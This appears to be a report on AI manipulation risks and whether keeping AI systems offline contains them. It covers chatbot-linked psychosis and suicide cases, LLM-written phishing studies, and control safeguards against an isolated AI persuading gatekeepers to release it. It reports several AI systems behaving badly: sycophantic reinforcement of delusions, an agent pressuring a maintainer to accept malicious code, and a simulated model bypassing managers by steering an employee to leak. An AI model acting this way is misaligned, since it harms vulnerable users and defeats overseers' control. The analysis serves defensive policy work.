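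The case report *"You're Not Crazy"* (Pierre et al., 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no previous psychosis who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. The chatbot warned her that it couldn't replace him, but it also told her that she wasn't crazy and encouraged the idea that some digital trace of him might exist. She was grieving, had gone without sleep and was taking a prescribed stimulant, and both lack of sleep and stimulants can contribute to psychosis. The conversation gave her delusion its content and may have strengthened it, but the report can't establish whether she would have become ill without the conversation.

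### Did the chatbot cause the harm?

Long conversations with a chatbot may be an early symptom of psychosis. People who are becoming psychotic may talk to a chatbot for hours because they have stopped sleeping, withdrawn from friends or become absorbed in an idea that nobody else will discuss. Some plaintiffs had a known condition before the events they describe, including a man with bipolar disorder who says that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking (Carroll, 2026, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*).

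A chatbot can still be partly responsible for harm to a user who was already ill. A friend who told a manic man that his plans were brilliant could make the episode much worse, and we would hold that friend partly responsible even though he hadn't caused the mania. Similarly, what a chatbot writes to a suicidal person on their worst night could determine whether they live, because suicidal thoughts often come and go, and someone who gets through that night may recover.

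Cases involving people with no known mental illness would be stronger evidence that chatbots can start a crisis. Habib's family says that he had no history of mental health problems and that police identified long exposure to AI-generated philosophical discussion as a contributing factor. But this account comes from the family and its lawyers, and teenagers often hide depression from their parents.

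The text of a conversation is better evidence of whether ChatGPT contributed to a suicide than the number of lawsuits, because it can show whether the model discouraged the person, merely failed to help, or supplied encouragement and a plan. If 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week really do show signs of suicidal planning, some of them will die by suicide whatever ChatGPT writes, so a death soon after a conversation could be a coincidence.

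OpenAI may be able to test more convincingly than anyone else whether sycophantic models cause delusions. It often releases a new version to a small share of its 800 million users first, and even a small share is far more than the 34,000 people per group that a trial would need. Past launches may therefore have created large comparison groups by accident. If users who happened to get a more sycophantic version later showed more signs of delusion than similar users who didn't, the model would be the most likely explanation. Researchers could study records from those launches without deliberately exposing anyone to a worse model, but they would need strict protection for users' privacy.

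The evidence so far indicates that chatbots have sometimes reinforced delusions and suicidal thoughts in already vulnerable people, and this probably made some of them worse. Nobody has a sound estimate of how many people this has happened to, how many of them would otherwise have been well, or how many others felt better because they had a chatbot to talk to.

### Whether the harm needs an internet connection

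ChatGPT's users reached it over the internet, but the harm alleged in most of these cases came from the conversation. A model doesn't need to browse the web to agree with a delusion, discuss nihilism or write a plan for stopping a medicine. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse, but an offline laptop or phone could store that kind of memory too.

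One early case involved a model that could have run offline. In 2023, the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that a man had died by suicide after six weeks of conversations about climate change with a chatbot on the app Chai. His widow believed that he would still be alive without the chatbot. It was based on GPT-J, a small model that anyone can download and run on a home computer. The man used it online, but its replies didn't depend on live information from the web.

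There is very little direct evidence about offline products. The consumer group U.S. PIRG tested several AI toys for *Trouble in Toyland 2025*. One of them, a teddy bear called Kumma, sent each conversation to GPT-4o in the cloud, so it wasn't isolated. It told the testers where to find knives and matches, and its safeguards weakened as conversations went on. The trials and clinical studies above don't separate online from offline models. The similarity of the text is a good reason to expect similar harm from an offline companion, but it is only indirect evidence.

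An internet connection can also protect users. OpenAI could replace the April 2025 update within about a day of deciding to, and it cut off Kumma's manufacturer after PIRG's findings. It also sends some sensitive conversations to safer models. A judge could order OpenAI to keep the alleged stalker's account blocked because OpenAI controlled access to it. An offline copy allows none of this, because the developer can't take it back. An offline companion also couldn't have alerted Habib's parents, as they say ChatGPT should have done.

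A developer who sells an offline model therefore has to make it safe before shipping it. OpenAI's own measurements suggest that training can help a great deal. On a set of deliberately difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, an October 2025 update raised the share of acceptable replies from 27% to 92%. On conversations about suicide and self-harm, the share rose from 77% to 91%. Automated graders produced these scores, and the clinicians who reviewed other replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about what was acceptable. The 27% score also means that the model OpenAI had chosen to replace GPT-4o did badly on the hardest cases before the update.

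The number of readers matters more for psychological harm than for the risk that a gatekeeper will release the system. At OpenAI's rates, if 50 people in a laboratory read an isolated model's output, none of them would show signs of psychosis or suicidal planning in most weeks. An offline companion with a million weekly users would have about 700 with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1,500 with signs of suicidal planning, and its developer could not identify them.

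## Messages, media and people who carry them out

A companion chatbot can harm only the people who talk to it or those around them. Far more people could receive an email an AI system drafted, see a picture it made or hear somebody repeat its words without ever talking to it. An isolated system can reach them only if a person takes its output outside, which is a real obstacle to email fraud.

### Fraudulent emails

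Phishing emails try to trick people into clicking a link, opening a file or giving away a password. In spear phishing, the sender tailors the message to the recipient. Early language models were mediocre at spear phishing. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), between 30% and 44% of recipients clicked a link in emails written by GPT-4, compared with 69% to 79% for emails that people wrote using expert guidelines.

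A year later the gap seemed to have closed. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, sent emails to 101 people in four groups. The click rate was 12% for an ordinary phishing email, 54% for an email by human experts, 54% for emails by an AI working alone, and 56% for emails by an AI with human help. But the AI wrote a separate email for each person using details it had found online, while the experts wrote one email for their whole group. With about 25 people per group, the true rate for each 54% result could be anywhere from 35% to 72%. Participants had signed up for what they thought were marketing emails, so they may have clicked more readily than usual. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), reports the same click rates.

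*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test on 7,741 staff at a German university.

| Email | Emails sent | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised by a human expert | 100 | 24.2% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Same email for everyone, written by a human | 2,166 | 4.1% |
| Same email for everyone, written by AI | 2,165 | 3.7% |

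(The 10.0% is a share of emails sent and the other rates are shares of emails delivered, which makes little difference.)

The human expert spent seven minutes on each target and did more than twice as well as the AI, which took about 45 seconds and cost three cents per email. When everyone received the same email, it made little difference whether a human or the AI had written it. According to Czybik and colleagues, *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier study at a large organisation, had reached a similar result.

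The study's main finding is that AI personalisation almost tripled the click rate, but the groups it compared were different. Everyone who received a personalised email had some public information online, while most people who received a generic one had none, and people with none clicked less. Among people with public information, about 7% clicked on the generic AI email. Compared with that rate, personalisation raised clicks by roughly half. This estimate is less certain because only about 300 people with public information got the generic AI email.

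More information about the target didn't help either. People with the most material online clicked on 6.3% of the personalised emails, about half the rate of the others, apparently because the models paraphrased long profiles and lost the telling details. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), by contrast, people rated AI-written emails as less suspicious the more personal they seemed, but survey ratings are weaker evidence than clicks at work.

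The university had warned its staff a week before the first emails, which probably reduced the click rates. It also let the emails past its spam filter, which would normally raise click rates, but the filter flagged only one email in 3,949 when the researchers tested it. Language models may be better at detecting phishing. In a test by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms. But the test included only 18 legitimate emails, so the model's true false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%, which would make it useless in a busy office.

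Both field tests used participants recruited around universities and measured clicks, but a person can click without giving anything away. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) reports that AI-written emails also fooled some of 108 older volunteers in California.

### Which steps need a network

Writing the email is only one part of the fraud, and it is the only part an isolated system can do alone.

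| Step | What an isolated system can do |
|---|---|
| Find targets and learn about them | Use only its own files and what its readers tell it |
| Write the message | All of it |
| Send the message | Nothing, unless a person sends it |
| See who clicks and answer replies | Nothing, unless a person reports back |

Czybik and colleagues used their own hardware to write personalised emails with models small enough to run on a single graphics card. They needed the internet to search for information and send the emails. Disconnecting a model from the internet therefore does not make its writing worse, but it prevents a misaligned system from running a campaign by itself.

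Isolating an AI system from the internet does not stop a criminal who owns the machine it runs on. Czybik and colleagues assume an attacker who runs models locally to keep his work secret. He could keep the model offline and use another computer to search the web and send emails. Isolation would even help him, because no AI company could see his requests or close his account.

An internet connection also lets a system pressure people who never chose to deal with it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cyber test in which the institute deliberately gave an agent internet access. The agent used false identities to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. An isolated system could draft the same messages, but it would have no accounts to post them from and couldn't read the maintainer's reply.

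### A message that leaves through an employee

An AI system that can't send a message itself may still get a person to send it. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026), which Anthropic published in July, describes a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.5 assisted the safety team at a fictional version of Anthropic. The model found evidence that the company was about to publish a misleading safety result, and managers told it to drop the matter. After failing to reach outsiders directly, it encouraged a junior employee to disclose the evidence, and she raised the issue with researchers at other companies.

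The model's motive appeared to be ethical. Lynch still called its behavior "AI out of control" in an interview for The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026), because nobody had told the model to leak anything and it was unclear who would be accountable for what it did. In the same article, Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, objected that researchers can construct such scenarios to get a particular outcome, and that Anthropic seems to have an incentive to present language models as very dangerous. Lynch and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately searched for failures and adjusted the scenario along the way.

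The simulation is also limited because another AI played the employee and every other human character. It shows what the model tried to do, but not whether a person would have gone along with it. A real employee has taken a chatbot's side before, as Lemoine did with LaMDA, but LaMDA is not known to have planned this.

Nobody knows how often a model would try to leak information through a person. When the researchers ran the scenario 20 times on each of 13 models, no model leaked the information directly in more than three runs. They couldn't measure how often models leaked it through a person, because they had no reliable automatic way to recognise such leaks. Each message to a colleague may look reasonable alone. A company would have the same difficulty, because software can easily block an email to an outside address but can't easily tell when a conversation between an assistant and an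 employee is leading towards a leak.

Checking the evidence wouldn't necessarily have prevented the disclosure, because the fictional employee looked at the files herself and they supported the model's concern. Verification protects people from false claims, but a system can also use true claims to persuade someone to break a rule. Sometimes the person will be right to break it, so an employer can't treat every such disclosure as manipulation.

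The assistant could read staff messages and write to several people, so it could work out who might be willing to help. The strictest isolation would remove this advantage, because a system with a single reader cannot choose whom to approach. A model on a closed office or military network might still have it, even though it cannot itself send messages out of the building. An organisation could reduce this risk by limiting which employees the model can contact and what it can read about them.

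### Articles, images and video that people publish

People can also publish an isolated system's work. The publisher supplies the audience, the accounts and perhaps a name that readers trust, so the public may never learn that an AI was involved.

Researchers know much less about the effects of such material than about conversations. In the 2025 experiments on political persuasion, a single message had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation, so text can persuade without a back-and-forth. But participants in those experiments were paid to pay attention, while an article has to compete for it. The closest thing to a real-world test is the AI-generated advertising in the American midterm elections, and there is almost no evidence that it won races. Even there, researchers can't separate the effect of using AI from that of the candidates, budgets and political climate.

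*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) describes an experiment in which 5,198 people either talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet about immigration or watched a video of a teacher explaining her support for a policy. The speaker in the video was human, so the experiment can't show how an AI-made video would affect people.

Images and video may also cause harm as false evidence rather than as argument. One viewer who acts on a fake photograph of a riot could hurt somebody. An offline model can make such a picture just as well as a connected one. But it has no access to current news, so a person would have to tell it which event to fake and then post the picture while people still cared about the event.

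When other people publish the system's work, the system mainly loses feedback. In a conversation, a reader who objects tells the system which argument has failed, and it can try another. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025), a set of experiments in Hebrew that compares one-off messages with live conversations, suggests that a persuader's ability to adapt matters as well as the arguments. An article can't adapt to its reader. Its author could learn from the response and write a better one, but an isolated system never receives the response. By contrast, the phishing tool that Heiding and colleagues built recorded every click and could use the results to revise later emails.

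Learning what persuades people from their reactions also requires a large audience. Suppose one version of an article changes the minds of 10% of its readers and another changes 4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the author would need results from about 280 readers of each version. A system with only one reader can't learn which version is more persuasive by watching his reactions, so he would have to bring in that information from outside.

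An employee could restore most of the feedback that isolation removed, without meaning any harm, by pasting last week's readership figures into the system and asking for more articles like the successful ones. Even if he never reports the results to the system, he may publish more of what does well and drop the rest. The published material would then become more effective although the system had learned nothing. Some chatbot personas may have spread in a similar way, because users copied the ones whose messages included requests to share them.

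Unlike a private conversation, a published text can be examined by many people. An expert who finds a false cancer cure in an article can warn its other readers, but nobody can do this for a claim that a system made to one person in a closed room.

### People who speak an AI's words

A person can also say an AI's words aloud. Corti and Gillespie (2015) studied this in *A truly human interface* by having a graduate student repeat a chatbot's replies as she heard them through an earpiece. They call such a person an echoborg.

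In the third experiment, 41 people had a ten-minute conversation with what they believed was another participant. Twenty spoke to the student face to face, and 21 read the chatbot's replies on a screen. Afterwards, 14 of those who read the replies said they had been talking to a computer, compared with three of those who met the student.

But the student didn't seem natural. Fifteen of the 20 suspected that she was acting or following a script, and people felt less comfortable with her than with the screen (3.4 out of 10, compared with 5.5). *The Body That Speaks*, a later overview, adds that some listeners thought the speaker had a condition such as social anxiety. The researchers blame the chatbots, which often failed to follow the conversation. Today's models rarely have this problem, so a modern echoborg would probably seem much less odd. In another experiment, when Corti and Gillespie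 told people that they might be talking to a machine, having a human speak the chatbot's words didn't help it pass as a person.

These experiments tested whether listeners could detect a computer, not whether it could persuade them. They are still relevant to one handicap of an isolated system, that its readers know they are dealing with a machine. Someone who hears the system's words from a colleague doesn't know they came from a machine, and may trust them as much as the colleague's own.

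A live earpiece would break the isolation, because it needs a connection to the machine. The speaker would have to memorise a script, which can't adapt to the listener, or carry a device that runs its own model. *LLAMAPIE* (2025) describes an assistant of roughly this kind. It whispers one to three words when they might help, and only the wearer can hear them.

A person who relays an AI's messages can screen them better when he has more time. Someone who takes a printed report home can decide not to pass it on. People can repeat speech they hear through an earpiece with a delay of only a few hundred milliseconds, which leaves almost no time to judge a sentence before saying it.

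Written suggestions give the speaker more, though perhaps not complete, control. *I, Robot?* (2025) is the diary of a person who communicates through a device and used an AI that suggested what to say next. While helping a friend fix a program, the diarist rejected 738 suggestions and accepted two. Over time, though, the diarist noticed the model "subtly steering dialogue" towards familiar patterns and words. This is one person's impression, and the diary can't show whether the suggestions influenced anyone the diarist talked to.

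## Rules and safeguards against manipulation by AI

Disconnecting an AI system from the internet doesn't filter what its users read, repeat or act on. Laws and company policies can require developers to test their models for manipulation, and an organisation can change how its staff use a model's answers. Lawmakers and companies wrote most current rules with widely used products in mind, so the rules are poorly suited to a system with only a handful of readers.

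### The European ban

The EU's AI Act has prohibited some manipulative systems since 2 February 2025, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*. Article 5(1)(a), which Inside Privacy quotes, covers subliminal techniques and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" whose objective or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the technique must also appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and be reasonably likely to cause significant harm to them or someone else.

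The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that later changes to the Commission's original proposal added manipulative and deceptive techniques to the subliminal ones, extended protection to groups as well as individuals, and covered unintended harmful effects. The Commission's non-binding guidelines confirm that the prohibition can apply even if no human intended the deception.

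The ban could apply if a misaligned system deceived an engineer into building a dangerous device, even though nobody at the company wanted that to happen. But the system must have used a manipulative technique as well as caused harm. The agent in the coin-flip experiment made an honest case for a sound method, so its conduct would probably be lawful, although it determined most of the analysts' choices. Sycophancy is harder to classify because habitual flattery may or may not count as manipulative. According to Arthur Cox, another law firm, the guidelines treat companion systems designed for engagement as unlikely to cause significant harm if they avoid manipulative practices.

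The ban covers using a system as well as selling it, so a company can't avoid it just by keeping a system in-house. Under the Act, putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. However, the Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market or into service, as well as systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The ban may therefore not cover a laboratory studying an unreleased model or an intelligence agency running one on a classified network, which are two of the most likely owners of an isolated system.

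### The code for the most advanced models

The AI Act separately requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess "systemic" risks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to comply. The code is voluntary, as its drafting chairs explain on artificialintelligenceact.eu, but it had 29 signatories by February 2026, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI (*GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026)). According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories must always assess four risks: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

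The code defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting beliefs or behaviour by targeting "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". A commander who reads an isolated system's advice is a high-stakes decision-maker. But the full assessment is due before a model goes on the market, and a company may never sell a model it keeps isolated. The code still partly covers such a model, because signatories also promise lighter tests throughout development.

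The code's security rules list AI models as possible insider threats, along with disgruntled employees and industrial spies. Yet the measure they specify against social engineering is filtering emails for suspicious links and attachments. This may stop an outside fraudster, but it doesn't protect employees from persuasive answers when they question an AI model. Rules on removable media help more because they limit what employees can carry out on a disk, although employees can still pass on what they remember.

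Signatories also have to report a death within 10 days of learning that their model's involvement led to it, and serious harm to someone's mental or physical health within 15 days. These deadlines could apply to cases like those in the ChatGPT lawsuits, but the developer of an offline AI companion might never learn about the harm.

Nobody has settled how to test for harmful manipulation under the code. The European Partnership for Democracy (2025) called the wording on democratic processes too abstract to act on and asked for it to name specific threats, such as personalised messages that discourage people from voting. The signatories' taskforce later discussed which scenarios were realistic, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. The examples were chatbots, applications and widely distributed content, and did not include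 advice to a single powerful reader.

### Google's threshold

AI companies also publish frameworks in which they promise extra safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability. Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Under the April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts and this could reasonably cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

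A Google representative told Axios that the company's new tests included human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google DeepMind (2026) describes how the tests work. Researchers record participants' views, then randomly assign them to a comparison group without AI, an AI that steers them without explicit instructions to manipulate, or an AI explicitly instructed to manipulate them. Afterwards, the researchers measure participants' views and behaviour again and explain the experiment to them.

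An automated summary of the work on Endigest reports nine studies in Britain, the United States and India. The AI was least effective on health, and success in one subject did not predict success in another. This is a problem for any single threshold. If a model's results on financial choices don't predict its results on health, they are unlikely to predict whether it could get a technician to connect a cable.

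Google requires safeguards for the manipulation threshold only when it releases a model outside the company, so a system whose output only Google's staff can read is exempt. Such a system might come under another threshold, which Google also applies to high-risk internal uses. That threshold covers models that can get around basic oversight and exploit details of their situation. Its definition doesn't mention persuasion, so whether it covers manipulation depends largely on whether Google would count persuading an overseer as circumventing oversight.

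For a highly manipulative model, Google recommends security that includes background checks and teams that look for insider threats. Measures to prevent one person from gaining access alone appear only at the next level up, which Google recommends for models that greatly accelerate AI research. Google argues that expensive security is harder to justify for manipulation because the harm develops slowly and society can defend itself. That reasoning fits propaganda, but a gatekeeper manipulated by the AI could act within minutes, leaving the rest of society no chance to respond.

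### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in 2023, listed persuasion as one of four risks to track. The highest risk level described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests, which is close to what critics of isolating AI systems as a safeguard fear. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion from the framework. OpenAI said it would instead rely on its rules for how models behave, a restriction on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

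In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. The following month, it still linked to the April 2025 version when it assessed the dangers of its Astra model in *Path to Astra*.

OpenAI addresses manipulation again in a different document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with European and Californian law. OpenAI has set three tiers of risk for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, which it too calls exploratory. Its definition covers election interference and campaigns to sway public opinion, but not the manipulation of high-stakes decision-makers, which the EU code includes. The framework covers internal use of a model only when the model might circumvent oversight.

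OpenAI argues that monitoring after release is often a better safeguard against manipulation than testing beforehand. The company can watch how people use ChatGPT, but it couldn't do that with a model that runs offline on a customer's laptop. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists alignment, sandboxing, blocking and monitoring as the company's safeguards. All four act on the model and its surroundings, not on the people who read its answers.

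In its 2024 policy on severe risks, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous, but it made no commitments about them because the capability was not well enough understood. Anthropic now has to assess manipulation because it signed the EU code.

### Whether persuasion needs a threshold

In Fortune (2025), one critic called OpenAI's decision a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive, and wondered whether the company was putting revenue first. An outside AI safety researcher thought terms of service could deal with malicious persuasion. He added that persuasion is hard to test before release, and is a vaguer and more ambivalent risk than help with a biological weapon. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI had dropped persuasion even as a subject for research, and said that including it had been one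 of the first version's strengths.

The objection about testing has weakened since then. Google's experiments and the persuasion contests measure how much a model can influence people, though nobody knows what score should count as dangerous. The ambivalence remains because doctors and fraudsters both persuade people, and a model that explains evidence well will score highly on many persuasion tests.

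OpenAI tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Influence over an electorate may not meet the last criterion, because it builds up slowly and opponents can answer it, but the release of a dangerous system easily meets it. OpenAI and Google both seem to have judged persuasion mainly by its effect on the public, which is the effect isolation reduces most.

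A persuasion threshold could also require safeguards before release. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model at the "Critical" level needs safeguards during development, when staff may be the only people reading its output. Had persuasion remained in the framework, a sufficiently persuasive model would have needed those safeguards even if OpenAI never released it.

### Several readers who must agree

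Since these rules seldom bind the owner of a staff-only system, much of the protection has to come from that owner. Organizations have long guarded against unreliable individuals by requiring more than one person to approve important actions. Armed forces require two people to act together before anyone can use a nuclear weapon, banks require a second signature on large payments, and OpenAI lists approval by several people among its controls on access to model weights. The AI Act has a similar rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until two qualified people have separately confirmed it.

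Requiring several people to agree is a much weaker safeguard if they tend to react alike. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an isolated system has a 10% chance of swaying each of three readers and gets what it wants only if all three agree. If their reactions are independent, its chance of success is 10% × 10% × 10%, or 0.1%. If they all respond alike half the time and independently the other half, its chance is half of 10% plus half of 0.1%, or about 5%.

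| How often the three respond alike | Chance that all three agree |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.1% |
| One time in ten | 1.1% |
| Half the time | 5.05% |
| Always | 10% |

Adding readers barely helps once they tend to respond alike. Suppose the AI has a 10% chance of persuading any one reader to release it. Ten readers who respond alike half the time would still all agree to release it about 5% of the time. The organisation would reduce the risk far more by making three readers less alike. If any one of three independent readers could release the system alone, the chance of release would be 27%, higher than with a single gatekeeper.

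Readers of the same text have several reasons to respond alike. A strong argument is strong for all of them, and any fact the text omits is missing for all of them. They probably have the same employer, similar training and the same pressure to get results. If they talk to one another, a reader may hear the argument again from a colleague he trusts. Each may check less carefully because he expects the others to check.

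Some of this is easy to reduce. Readers can write down their decisions before discussing them, and an organisation can choose people from different professions who report to different managers. Private conversations with the system would keep readers from influencing each other but let the system tailor its arguments to each person, which might raise the 10%.

Requiring unanimous approval also blocks more good requests. If each of three readers independently approved a good request 90% of the time, all three would approve it only 73% of the time. An organisation could accept that when deciding whether to connect a dangerous system to a network, but hardly for every routine question.

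### Waiting before acting

EU consumer law already protects people against persuasion by giving them 14 days to cancel most purchases they make online or from a doorstep seller. A gatekeeper who releases an isolated AI can't reverse that decision, so the waiting period has to come before the release.

The persuasion experiments suggest that waiting would help, since more than half of the average effect had faded after a month. If half of the persuaded readers changed their minds while waiting, each reader's chance of giving in would fall from 10% to 5%, and the chance of all three agreeing from about 5% to 2.5%. The halving is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how fading attitudes would affect such a decision.

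Delaying a decision does little to make up for missing information. A commander who read a summary that left out the evidence against a strike won't discover that evidence by waiting. Delay also doesn't help someone whose nightly conversations with an AI are themselves harmful.

An AI system might try to get around a waiting period by claiming an emergency, such as that thousands of people will die unless somebody acts tonight. Occasionally that could be true, so the organisation should decide in advance who can shorten the wait, and choose someone who hasn't been talking to the system.

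### Checking with an independent source

When an email asks a company to send a supplier's payments to a new bank account, careful staff phone the supplier on a number they already have rather than one given in the email, which a fraudster may have written. People who read an isolated AI system's output can apply the same rule by checking its claims against sources it did not recommend.

The experiments with true but misleading statements showed that checking facts one by one won't reveal a slanted selection. A stronger method is to have someone answer the original question from the original evidence, without seeing the system's answer or a colleague's summary of it. Withholding the summary matters because the analysts in the coin-flip experiment often repeated the agent's arguments as their own.

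Such a person could be valuable. Suppose, using the same invented numbers, that two of the three readers see the system's text and respond alike half the time. The third works independently and has a 10% chance of approving the same bad request for his own reasons. The chance that all three approve the request is then about 0.55%, roughly a ninth of the chance when all three read the text.

This works only for questions that people can answer without the system. For designs that no human could produce, limits on the length or form of its answers may be easier to enforce.

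### Training readers

Ordinary security training is a discouraging precedent for teaching people to resist manipulation by AI. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports on ten simulated phishing campaigns sent to more than 19,500 employees of an American healthcare organisation over eight months. Employees who had recently completed the annual course were no better at resisting the phishing emails than other employees. Lessons that appeared after someone clicked lowered the failure rate by only about two percentage points, and most people spent very little time on them.

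Practice with feedback may teach people to resist manipulation better than a lecture does. The quiz takers whom Claude tried to mislead learned to resist its false arguments, but a system that rarely lied would give its readers little practice.

Airport screeners rarely see a real bomb, so airports keep them alert by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. An organisation could likewise plant false or slanted answers among an isolated system's real ones and tell readers afterwards which they had missed. Arthur Cox notes that the EU guidelines treat simulated phishing for training as unlikely to cause significant harm, so similar exercises would probably be lawful.

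Planted answers would also let testers measure how often each reader is fooled and how often all of them are fooled together, and these rates would replace the invented numbers above. The measurements would apply only to tricks the testers had thought of, and a more capable system might find others.

### Labels on AI text

Since 2 August 2026, EU law has required chatbot providers to tell users they are dealing with an AI. It has also required publishers to label deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest. The European Commission (2026) expects these rules to reduce the risk of deception and manipulation.

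Experiments support the first aim more than the second. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. They told some participants that an AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved people's views by almost ten percentage points on average. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no clear difference to how far people's views moved, how accurate they judged the message to be, or whether they would share it.

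*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) found that labelling news headlines as AI-generated made them seem less accurate and made people less willing to share them. Its two experiments involved 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The effect was a third as large as that of labelling a headline false, and it applied to true headlines as well as false ones. One possible reason this result differs from the one for policy messages is that a headline offers no argument, so readers have little except its source to judge it by, while a policy message gives reasons that look the same whoever wrote them.

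Labelling text as AI-generated adds little for people who work with an isolated system, because they already know an AI wrote it. Labels could matter more once somebody shares the text outside, but the AI Act doesn't require one on public-interest text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. An employee could therefore review an offline assistant's article about a false cancer cure, take editorial responsibility for it, and lawfully publish it without a label.

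Altay and Gilardi found that people distrusted the labelled headlines because they assumed that an AI had written them without supervision. Readers may need to know what a person checked more than whether an AI wrote the text. For example, a commander who read "nobody has compared this summary with the original reports" on a military briefing would know what to do next, but one who read only "AI-generated" would not.
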